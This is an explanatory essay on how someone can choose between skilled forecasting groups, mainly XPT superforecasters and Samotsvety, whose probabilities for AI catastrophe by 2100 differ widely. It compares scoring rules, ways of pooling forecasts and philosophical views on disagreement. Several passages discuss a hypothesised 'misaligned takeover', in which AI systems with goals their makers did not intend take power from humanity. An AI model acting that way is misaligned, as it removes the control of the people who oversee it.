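# Choosing which skilled forecasters to defer to when they disagree about AI risk

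## The forecasters and the numbers they give

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers rank the forecasters by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Some people consistently do well. Someone who wants to know how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, but has no good way to judge the technical arguments, might sensibly defer to these forecasters.

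Skilled forecasters disagree about AI risk, so someone who trusts the best of them still has at least two answers to choose from. In 2022 a group of 88 superforecasters, people with certified records of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a median probability of 2.13% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a small team that had won a forecasting competition called CSET-Foretell, gave a 25% probability that AI systems would take control from humanity by 2100.

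### Measuring forecasting skill

The most common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an event a 90% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it happens, Ana scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it does not, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 and shows no skill.

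Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Some tournaments use an older version of the score that adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Scores from different sites are therefore not always directly comparable.

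The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is useful because the difference between two people's log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one of them over the other. If the event that Ana and Ben forecast happens, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1 in Ana's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1 in Ben's. Over many questions the ratios multiply, so the log scores add.

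This arithmetic also shows why we can't wait to see whether an AI catastrophe happens to identify the better forecasters. Suppose two people give 2% and 25% to a catastrophe by 2100, and it doesn't happen. The ratio in favour of the lower forecast is 0.98/0.75, about 1.3 to 1, which is less than Ana gained from a single ordinary question. If the catastrophe did happen, the ratio would favour the higher forecast by more than 12 to 1, but the information would come too late to be of much use. Evidence of skill therefore has to come from other questions, most of which concern politics and economics over a year or so.

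### Who the groups are

Superforecasters got their name from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers, picked the most accurate 2% each year, and put them on teams together the next year. A successor organisation still certifies new superforecasters.

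The best-known superforecaster estimates of AI risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular risks, including AI. They spent four months making forecasts and arguing with each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two headcounts are sometimes reversed. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the text, but the accompanying table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

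Samotsvety began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland competed as a team on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, later renamed INFER. They then invited others with strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives Yagudin's Brier score there as 0.185, against a median of 0.275. A few members are also superforecasters. The group leans towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, because it found some members through social connections.

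Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. Its claim to accuracy rests on combining many people's answers. It shows the public a median of its users' forecasts, and for some years it also calculated a second figure that gave more weight to users with better records.

### The estimates

Metaculus has no single current forecast for the event that the XPT superforecasters put at 2.13%, but we can estimate one by multiplying the answers to two of its questions. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) covers a fall of that size within any five years, from any cause. In August 2025, the median answer from 398 forecasters was 35%. By mid-2026, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to AI. The product is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%.

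*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is a more direct source for extinction. It is almost exactly the XPT's extinction question, and 76 forecasters on the site arrived at 2%.

| Group | Date | Forecasters | Event | Estimate | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Jun–Oct 2022 | 88 | AI catastrophe by 2100: more than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | Median |
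| XPT superforecasters | Jun–Oct 2022 | 88 | AI extinction by 2100: fewer than 5,000 humans left | 0.38% | Median |
| XPT AI experts | Jun–Oct 2022 | 30 | AI catastrophe by 2100, as above | 12% | Median |
| XPT AI experts | Jun–Oct 2022 | 29 | AI extinction by 2100, as above | 3% | Median |
| Samotsvety | Sep 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% | Highest and lowest dropped, then geometric mean of odds |
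| Metaculus | 2022 | – | AI failure cuts population by more than 10%, by 2100 | 3.99% | Weighted by past accuracy |
| Metaculus | 2022 | – | AI failure cuts population by 95% or more, by 2100 | 1.9% | Weighted by past accuracy |
| Metaculus | 2025–26 | 398 and 468 | AI failure cuts population by 10% or more, by 2100 | about 9% | Product of two medians |
| lbiii on Metaculus | 2024 or later | 76 | AI cuts population below 5,000, before 2100 | 2% | Median |
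| Samotsvety | Oct 2024 | 6 | AI causes over 1 million deaths in one year, within ten years | 10% | Geometric mean of odds |

In 2022 Metaculus put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3.99%, less than twice the superforecasters' figure and about a sixth of Samotsvety's. So amateurs on internet platforms don't always give much higher estimates than certified superforecasters. On extinction, though, Metaculus users are closer to the XPT's AI experts, and their 2% is about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

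The newer figure of 9% lies between the two camps. Some of the rise since 2022 may come from the change of method. The old numbers gave extra weight to accurate users, while the new one does not and combines two medians taken about a year apart. But the weighted figure had already reached about 6% by September 2023, so at least part of the rise is probably a real change of opinion. There is little agreement behind any of these numbers. On Tamay's question, the middle half of forecasts ran from 10% to 60%, and an earlier copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gives a range of 10% to 67% for the share of the risk due to AI.

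### Different events, different numbers

People who quote a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI disaster, mean different disasters. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. The forecasts in the table also refer to different disasters, although the forecasters were more careful to write down what they meant.

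Forecasters can give very different probabilities for AI risk without contradicting themselves, because the events they are asked about can differ greatly in severity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow in the years to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid.

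Samotsvety's estimate from October 2024 belongs somewhere in the middle of that range. Its threshold of a million deaths in a year is about one eight-hundredth of the toll that the XPT counted as a catastrophe, and its window is ten years, while the XPT's ran to 2100. Deaths in a war fought with AI could also count. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives by then, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, and most of it depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. The 10% is therefore not a revision of the 25% from 2022.

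The most important comparison for the puzzle is between Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 2.13%, but the two questions differ in three ways. First, Samotsvety's forecasters estimated the chance of a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take power away from humanity. Humans might survive that in large numbers, in which case it would not be a catastrophe by the XPT's definition. Second, the XPT question covered any way AI could cause mass death, including deliberate misuse by people, which need not involve a takeover. Third, Samotsvety's figure is conditional on no other catastrophe happening before the arrival of APS systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced capabilities, can plan, and is aware of its strategic position.

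Removing the condition that no such catastrophe comes before advanced AI would lower Samotsvety's 25% estimate only slightly. The unconditional estimate is 25% multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. The XPT superforecasters put the total risk of catastrophe by 2100, from every cause including AI, at about 9%. Even if all of that risk came before advanced AI, Samotsvety's figure would fall to about 23%.

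The difference between takeover and mass death could explain more of the gap. Suppose that half of all takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity. Samotsvety's number for the XPT event would then be about 11%, still five times the superforecasters' median, even before adding any risk from misuse. Definitions alone could explain the superforecasters' 2.13% only if fewer than one takeover in ten caused deaths on that scale. Someone might believe that, but it would be a surprisingly mild view of what happens after humanity loses control. The definitions probably account for part of the gap, perhaps a factor of two or three, and the rest is real disagreement.

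### Combining the answers

The groups also combined individual forecasts in different ways, which affects the result. The XPT figures are medians. Samotsvety converts each probability into odds (25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.33), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

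The six forecasts behind the 2024 estimate were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their geometric mean of odds is 9.7%, which Samotsvety rounded to 10%. The median is 13%, and the plain average is just over 17%. With forecasts this far apart, the choice of method can nearly double the combined estimate. The individual forecasts are uncertain too, and one forecaster admitted to swinging between 0.2% and 20%.

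For the 2022 estimate, however, no choice of average could close the gap. The eleven forecasts that Samotsvety collected ran from 3% to 91.5%, so any average of them must be above the superforecasters' median of 2.13%. Lifland also calculated a figure for the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before they joined, to reduce the worry that the group had recruited people who already agreed. That figure was 14%, which is much lower than 25% and comes from a tiny sample, but is still more than six times the superforecasters' median.

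In one case, both groups answered questions that assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. They used essentially the same definition of AGI, which was cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the XPT, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 1% to human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The events differ, because an existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. But the superforecasters' estimates were far below Samotsvety's even on the assumption that AGI would arrive, so doubt about whether such powerful AI will be built can't be the whole reason for their low numbers.

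## What deferring to skill requires when two skilled groups disagree

Deferring to someone means adopting their probability because of who they are, without checking their reasons. The advice to defer to the most skilled forecasters is easy to follow when one group is clearly the most skilled, or when the skilled groups agree. But superforecasters and Samotsvety both have good records, and their probabilities for AI risk are far apart. Following the advice here requires something more, such as a way to rank the groups or a formula for combining their answers.

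### What an outsider can go on

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none worth trusting, and so can't judge the experts' answers directly. The novice can instead use five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with them, others' assessments of their competence (including credentials), signs of bias, and their track records.

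The experts' arguments can help a novice in two ways. A novice who understands an expert's premises, and sees that they support the conclusion, can accept the conclusion directly. Goldman thinks this is difficult because only experts can check many of the premises. A novice can also watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though quick and confident replies may only show practice at debating. In the XPT, neither side persuaded the other, so a spectator can't name an obvious winner.

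Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since authorities award them to people who have learned the methods and facts those authorities consider basic. Superforecasters earn their title through their scores, so counting the title as well as their track record would count the same evidence twice.

Bias can be easier for a novice to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The forecasting groups show no such stark contrast. Samotsvety leans towards effective altruism, and Lifland's figure of 14% for the less involved members was a rough attempt to correct for that. Superforecasters built their reputations on short-term questions, where "nothing dramatic will happen" is often the right answer, and they may be too quick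 to give it elsewhere.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can often check an expert's answers once time has passed. In 2000, only specialists could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone keeps answering such questions correctly in advance, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that this person has real expertise.

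But Goldman has in mind a track record in the same domain as the disputed question. Nobody has one for AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and the forecasts run to 2100. Forecasters' existing records come from other questions, and a novice needs some reason to think those records are relevant.

### Equal weight and its critics

Suppose a reader decides that the two groups are equally good forecasters. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, on which you should give the opinion of someone you consider your equal as much weight as your own.

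In Elga's main argument, you watch the finish of a horse race with a friend whom you consider just as good a judge. You think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever this happened. After many such disagreements, you could conclude that you were the better judge without looking up any results. That is absurd, so you should think you and your friend are equally likely to be right. Elga argues that the same applies when two people assess a body of evidence.

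The equal weight view covers only people you already rate as equals, so it is less demanding than it sounds. In its general form, the weight you give an advisor depends on how likely you thought they were to be right if you disagreed, leaving aside your reasoning about the disputed question. Elga offers no method for estimating that likelihood, and describes the problem as huge, difficult and different for every domain. Someone choosing between two groups of forecasters needs such a method.

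Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether humans have souls and what rights people have. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth an equal on abortion either, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga thinks Ann can't set those questions aside and judge Beth by her ability in mathematics or film criticism instead, because the two women's ethical views also affect what they think makes someone good at ethics.

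The dispute about AI risk has the same structure. People who expect powerful AI soon, and think it will be hard to control, believe that most superforecasters are wrong about several related questions, and the superforecasters can say the same about them. The two groups also disagree about whether success at geopolitical forecasting makes someone good at judging AI risk, so neither can use that success as a neutral test of whose judgment is better.

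In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that under the equal weight view the original evidence stops mattering. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis 20%. One gives it 20% and the other gives it 80%. On the equal weight view both should move to 50%, even though the first person read the evidence correctly. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. The view implies that once they meet and split the difference, it is reasonable for them to give the hypothesis 80%.

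Kelly argues instead that people should consider both the evidence and each other's opinions, with no fixed formula for balancing them. But Kelly concedes that a third person who can't examine the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people said 20% and 80%, could reasonably settle on 50%. Elga and Kelly therefore give much the same advice to readers who can't assess the arguments about AI, but they disagree about what readers who can assess them should do.

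### Following one group or pooling both

A reader could adopt one of four main rules: follow the single best group, pool the groups' forecasts, weight them by past performance, or stop deferring and judge the arguments.

Following the best group gives an estimate of either 2.13% or 25%. This rule is fragile when the groups are close in skill, because a slight change in scores could reverse the ranking of Samotsvety and the superforecasters and change a reader's estimate by a factor of almost twelve. Elga's remarks about complete deference also count against the rule. Even with an excellent advisor, a reader should allow for the chance of having chosen the wrong one.

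Pooling avoids the jump, but it requires choosing a formula. In Kelly's example, every sensible average of 20% and 80% is 50%, because the two numbers are equally far from 50%. But different averages of 2.13% and 25% give different answers. The calculations below treat these two numbers as forecasts of the same event, although one concerns mass death and the other a takeover.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the superforecasters have weight *w*, it is *w* × 2.13% + (1 − *w*) × 25%. The log-odds pool applies the same weights to Samotsvety's method, which averages the logarithms of the odds.

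| Weights | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to the superforecasters | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Equal | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Two-thirds to Samotsvety | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The choice of formula matters about as much as the choice of which group to favor. At equal weights, the linear result is 1.7 times the log-odds result. Giving the larger share of the weight to Samotsvety instead of the superforecasters multiplies the linear result by 1.8 and the log-odds result by 2.3. But every result in the table is between 2.4 and 8 times the superforecasters' estimate. A reader would have to give the superforecasters 87% of the weight in the log-odds pool, or 96% in the linear one, to bring the pooled estimate down to 3%.

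Adjusting for the difference between the two forecast events lowers these figures but doesn't change the pattern. Samotsvety's 25% falls to about 23% without the condition that no other catastrophe comes first. If half of all takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, the comparable estimate would be about 11%. The equal-weight pools would then be about 7% (linear) and 5% (log-odds), still more than twice the superforecasters' number.

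Which formula is better depends partly on why the reader thinks the groups disagree. The linear pool suits someone who believes one group is basically right but doesn't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 2.13% and a 50% chance that it is 25%, the overall risk is 13.6%. The log-odds pool suits someone who sees both forecasts as rough estimates of the same quantity, with errors that tend to multiply the odds. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of 15, and the log-odds pool takes their geometric mean.

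The log-odds pool also gives the same answer whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. If everyone learns a new fact that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the log-odds pool gives 14.6% whether each group updates first or the reader updates the pooled number afterwards. The linear pool gives 22.1% if the groups update first and 23.9% if the reader updates afterwards, unless the reader also changes the weights.

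A third formula, the plain geometric mean of the probabilities, is best avoided for a yes-or-no question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of about 0.1. The geometric mean of the chances that the event doesn't happen is also about 0.1, so the two answers don't add up to 1. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem.

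### Why 88 people don't outweigh 11

The XPT superforecasters outnumbered Samotsvety's forecasters by eight to one. If each forecaster counted equally and was assigned their group's estimate, the linear pool would be 4.7% and the log-odds pool 2.9%. Both are much closer to the lower estimate than the results of weighting the two groups equally.

Goldman explains why counting people in this way can be a mistake. Suppose an expert accepts a certain kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% when it is false. Hearing that the expert accepts such a claim should double your odds that it is true. If a second expert of the same quality independently agrees, your odds should double again. But if the second person copies the first, they would agree whether or not the claim was true, so their agreement should not change your odds. Even someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the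 time adds nothing if they are just as likely to follow when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right.

Forecasters in the same group often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* members is only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 88 superforecasters are equivalent to 3.2 independent people and Samotsvety's eleven to 2.75. No group of any size could be equivalent to more than 3.3. If individuals in both groups were equally good and the groups' errors were unrelated, the superforecasters should get 54% of the weight, compared with 89% in a headcount. The pooled estimates would then be 12.6% and 7.1%, close to those with equal weights.

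Members of each group are likely to share errors, because the XPT participants spent months reading each other's arguments and Samotsvety recruited some of its members through social connections. Kelly repeats a story from the philosopher G. A. Cohen that shows how strong such effects can be, even among professional philosophers. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. They had all heard the arguments, but from different teachers. An outsider would learn very little about who was right from the views of another hundred Oxford graduates.

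### Weighting by past performance

A reader could give more weight to forecasters with better scores instead of counting people or treating the groups as equals. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which the statistician Roger Cooke developed for scientific and engineering questions that existing data can't settle.

Experts in a classical-model study give ranges for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. They typically give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. The analysts then calculate two scores from the calibration questions. One is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this badly by chance. The other rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could always be safe by giving very wide ones. The analysts multiply the two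 scores, drop experts whose ranges miss too often, and use the products as weights in a linear pool.

Checking experts this way is worthwhile because many do badly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In their 2017 analysis, also of 33 studies, they weighted experts by their performance on some of the calibration questions and tested the weights on the rest. The performance-weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times.

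This is good evidence that past performance can improve a pool, but it is less encouraging for AI risk than it looks. On the test questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower, an advantage that a single probability for a yes-or-no event can't have. The test also compared performance on some calibration questions with performance on others, because the true values of the quantities the studies were about rarely become known, a problem that is extreme for AI catastrophe.

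Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, developed a different way to weight forecasters. They measure each person's contribution as the difference between the crowd's average score with that person's forecasts and without them. People contribute most when they are right and nearly everyone else is wrong. Forecasters who improve the crowd's score get weight in proportion to their contribution, and the rest get none.

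Budescu and Chen tested the idea on 104 current events, using forecasts from the 420 volunteers on a public website who had answered at least ten questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 75, the simple average of the forecasts scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average scored 88.3, which closes about 28% of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past scores gave 77.4, worse than the simple average. Forecasters' scores tend to rise and fall together as events turn out to be predictable or surprising, so raw scores don't separate them well. Volunteers also chose their own questions, so a high score could partly reflect easy ones.

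A reader choosing between two skilled groups on AI risk should therefore want to know how both did on the same questions, and which was right when they disagreed. Separate averages from different websites are a poor substitute. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), including Tetlock and Mellers, later applied contribution weights to a geopolitical tournament that ran for several years, so the method can work with the kind of data superforecasters produce.

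Budescu and Chen's second study, which used professional forecasts of European inflation, is evidence for relying on a few proven forecasters rather than only one or two. A simple average of the six best contributors beat the average of everyone, but using fewer than three people gave worse results than using the whole crowd.

### Whether the record is about the right thing

All performance weights depend on the assumption that people who did well on the scored questions will do well on the question at hand. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call this one of the Classical Model's main assumptions and rank calibration questions by how well they support it. The best are predictions in the same subject as the target question. Predictions in a neighbouring subject are reasonably good, as are questions about existing facts in the same subject that the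 experts don't know. Questions about existing facts in a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

Hanea and Nane describe a case in which researchers wanted to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed on that parasite in that oyster, so the calibration questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions much further from AI catastrophe than those calibration questions were from the new infection. Forecasts of AI progress are closer, and would probably count as predictions in a neighbouring subject.

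Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone who is good at one type of task will be good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. Forecasting whether a ceasefire will last until June is a different task from estimating the probability of an unprecedented event over 75 years.

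Skill can fail to carry over even between subjects that seem close. Among the professional forecasters Budescu and Chen studied, only 27% improved the crowd's forecasts of both European inflation and economic growth, while 41% improved one and worsened the other. In the study of current events, however, people who contributed more to the crowd's accuracy in one domain also tended to contribute more in others, especially across politics, policy and military affairs. Some general forecasting skill therefore seems to exist, at least within geopolitics.

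Longer track records are often less relevant to the question at hand. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* notes that scientific and engineering studies lack the thousands of experts and years of data per panel that forecasts of current events have. The longest and most reliable records are therefore mostly about politics and economics.

How much a better record on ordinary questions should count depends on how likely it is to be relevant to AI catastrophe. Suppose the superforecasters' record were so much better than Samotsvety's that, if it were fully relevant, a reader should ignore Samotsvety. If there is only a 50% chance that the record is relevant, and the groups deserve equal weight if it isn't, the superforecasters get 75% of the weight. The linear pool is then 7.8%, more than three times the superforecasters' own figure. If Samotsvety had the much better record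 instead, the pool would be 19.3%, still below Samotsvety's 25%.

### Larsen's requirement, applied to both sides

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, takes a stricter view of whether skill carries over between fields. Larsen argues that superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind, because people often have good judgement in their own field and wild opinions outside it. On this view, a good record is a reason to defer only if it comes from the same field. Larsen thinks the superforecasters' record on AI is poor, because they have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests.

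Larsen accepts three other reasons to defer to people. They may belong to a field that reliably selects people for true beliefs, as mathematics does because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. They may regularly change your mind with correct arguments. Or they may be honest and much more intelligent than you. Larsen thinks that none of these reasons applies to superforecasters. In Larsen's experience, they are sensible people who don't know much about AI and who rely on arguments such as that new technology rarely causes extinction. Larsen thinks it is wrong to compare superintelligent AI to ordinary inventions, because it would be more like a new and cleverer species.

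If the domain is AI catastrophe, the same argument also disqualifies the groups with high estimates. Samotsvety has no more of a record there than anyone else. The study of AI catastrophe also hasn't been able to select people for being right, as mathematics does, because nobody can check the answers, and this applies to AI safety researchers as much as to superforecasters. A reader who took Larsen's requirement literally would have to set aside both the 25% and the 2.13%, and would be left with whatever they believed before hearing either number.

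If the domain is AI progress, some people with high estimates may qualify, and the superforecasters may not. But this requirement is looser than the one Larsen began with, because it treats success on one kind of question, such as how well AI systems will do on a mathematics test next year, as evidence of good judgement about a rather different one. By the same reasoning, a record in geopolitics should presumably count for something too. Whether a catastrophe happens would depend on regulation, international rivalry and how fast companies adopt new systems, as well as on technical progress, and no group has a proven record on all of these.

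Larsen's point about correct arguments favours one side, but only for people who already have views. Larsen accepts that these people would be using their own opinions about AI to dismiss the superforecasters'. Ann dismisses Beth's views in the same way, and Elga would not call that unreasonable. But a superforecaster who thinks the comparison with a new species is fanciful can use the same method to dismiss Larsen. The method doesn't help a reader who turned to the forecasters because they couldn't judge the comparison themselves.

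It is better to discount a group's forecasting record by how little it resembles the question than to accept or reject the record outright. The less the resemblance, the closer a reader should stay to weighting the groups equally, or to their own prior view if they have one. Applying this discount to both groups weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over Samotsvety and also the case for the reverse.

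### Judging the arguments instead

Larsen would prefer people to defer less in general. When everyone adjusts towards everyone else's opinion, fewer people produce new ideas, and a mistake can spread through a whole community. The group benefits more if people say what they themselves think, even if each person is right slightly less often as a result.

That is a good reason for people to state their own views, but not to act on them alone. Someone deciding how to spend money or plan a career wants the most accurate probability available, and other people's forecasts may help. A person can argue for 40% in a discussion and still use a lower number when deciding.

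Kelly, who thinks the evidence still matters when people disagree, also rejects ignoring others. If a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture, and several colleagues she shows it to separately each say it contains an error, she should become less confident even though she is right. She knows she sometimes makes mistakes and can't be certain this isn't one of them. But if a friend calculates that your share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill was less than that, you can dismiss the answer however good the friend usually is at arithmetic. Neither 2.13% nor 25% is absurd in that way.

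Novices may not be able to judge the experts' arguments for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to the literature that Goldman started, calls this approach extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage. It also questions whether novices do much better by assessing how reliable the experts are. The prospects may be slightly better for AI risk, because many of the central arguments are in ordinary language and don't rest on a settled science that takes years to learn. But superforecasters and specialists read many of the same arguments and still disagreed, so a newcomer who finds one side obviously correct has probably missed something.

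If you form your own opinion, you can treat it as one more forecast. Suppose you arrive at 10% after reading both sides, and make the generous assumption that you are as good a judge as either group. If you and the two groups each get a third of the weight, the linear pool moves from 13.6% to 12.4% and the log-odds pool from 7.8% to 8.5%. Your view would make much difference only if it were more extreme, or if you trusted yourself more than people who have proved their skill on other questions.

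Deference can't settle which of these rules to use, because thoughtful people disagree about the rules as well. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, shows that this creates a logical problem. Suppose you always move towards the opinion of anyone you respect, and then you meet someone you respect who thinks you shouldn't. Following your policy now requires you to move away from it. Elga's solution is to move towards others' opinions on most subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. A reader could therefore pool Samotsvety's forecast with the superforecasters' without having to compromise between pooling and Larsen's advice to ignore them.

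## Comparing the track records of Samotsvety, superforecasters and Metaculus

One way to settle the disagreement would be to show that Samotsvety is better at forecasting than the others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called its members some of the best superforecasters in the world. In a passage that Samotsvety quotes on its website, he added that if tournaments exist to show whom to trust, the answer is "these guys". He based this praise on the team's performance on a single forecasting site.

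### Samotsvety's results on INFER

INFER asked mainly about technology and geopolitics. On each question, it subtracted the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes a forecaster's accuracy score as cumulative, so a season's result is a total over many questions.

Samotsvety reports winning the first two seasons by wide margins. The numbers of ranked forecasters below come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER).

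| Season | Ranked forecasters | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" | Members' individual places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2020 – Mar 2021 | 152 | −0.912 | −0.062 | – | 5th, 6th, 7th |
| Mar – Dec 2021 | 397 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th |

By September 2022 the team was leading the third season too, although its members were taking part less. They also held the top four places in the all-time ranking.

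In 2021 Samotsvety's score was 3.7 times the runner-up's, but the score is a total, so it depends on how many questions a team answers as well as how accurate it is. A team that beats the crowd by 0.05 on 65 questions gets about the same score as one that beats it by 0.1 on 33. Samotsvety doesn't say how many questions its totals cover. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 298 scored questions over all seven seasons, so the first two seasons must have had considerably fewer.

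Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, came first on the all-time ranking, but Lifland's scores on individual questions give a better idea of the size of the advantage than the ranking does. Lifland beat the crowd by an average of 0.015 on 20 questions that the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists for the 2020 season, and by an average of 0.061 on 20 more from its list that resolved in January and February 2022. The average over all 40 was 0.038, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.016. Lifland did better than the crowd on 28 of the 40.

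That is decent evidence that Lifland is a better forecaster than the INFER crowd, though forecasters could skip any question they liked. The crowd was made up of analysts, subject experts and members of the public, so beating it doesn't show that someone is better than a superforecaster.

Eight of the sixteen members whom Samotsvety profiles are also superforecasters: Jonathan Mann, Juan Cambeiro, Sam Glover, Gregory Lewis, Jared Leibowich, Tolga Bilge, Vidur Kapur and a forecaster who goes by belikewater. Twelve members give their scores on Good Judgment Open, along with the median score of other people on the same questions. Scores average 73% of the median for both the eight superforecasters and the other four members.

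Four of the eleven people behind Samotsvety's 2022 AI forecasts (Bilge, Cambeiro, Leibowich and Mann) are on that list of superforecasters, though some may have earned the title afterwards. All eleven gave AI takeover a probability of at least 3%, which is higher than the median XPT superforecaster gave AI catastrophe. So certified superforecasters don't all agree with the XPT's low numbers.

### Lifland's ranking

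In September 2022, Lifland published Samotsvety's AI forecasts along with a personal ranking of whose forecasts of AI risk to defer to. The top place went to individuals with generally excellent judgement who had spent a very long time on the question, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, the creator of a well-known model of when transformative AI might arrive. Samotsvety came second and an average of superforecasters third. AI specialists with good judgement who hadn't thought much about forecasting the risk came fourth, though Lifland was unsure about this and could imagine placing them as high as second. Lifland gave little weight to everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers.

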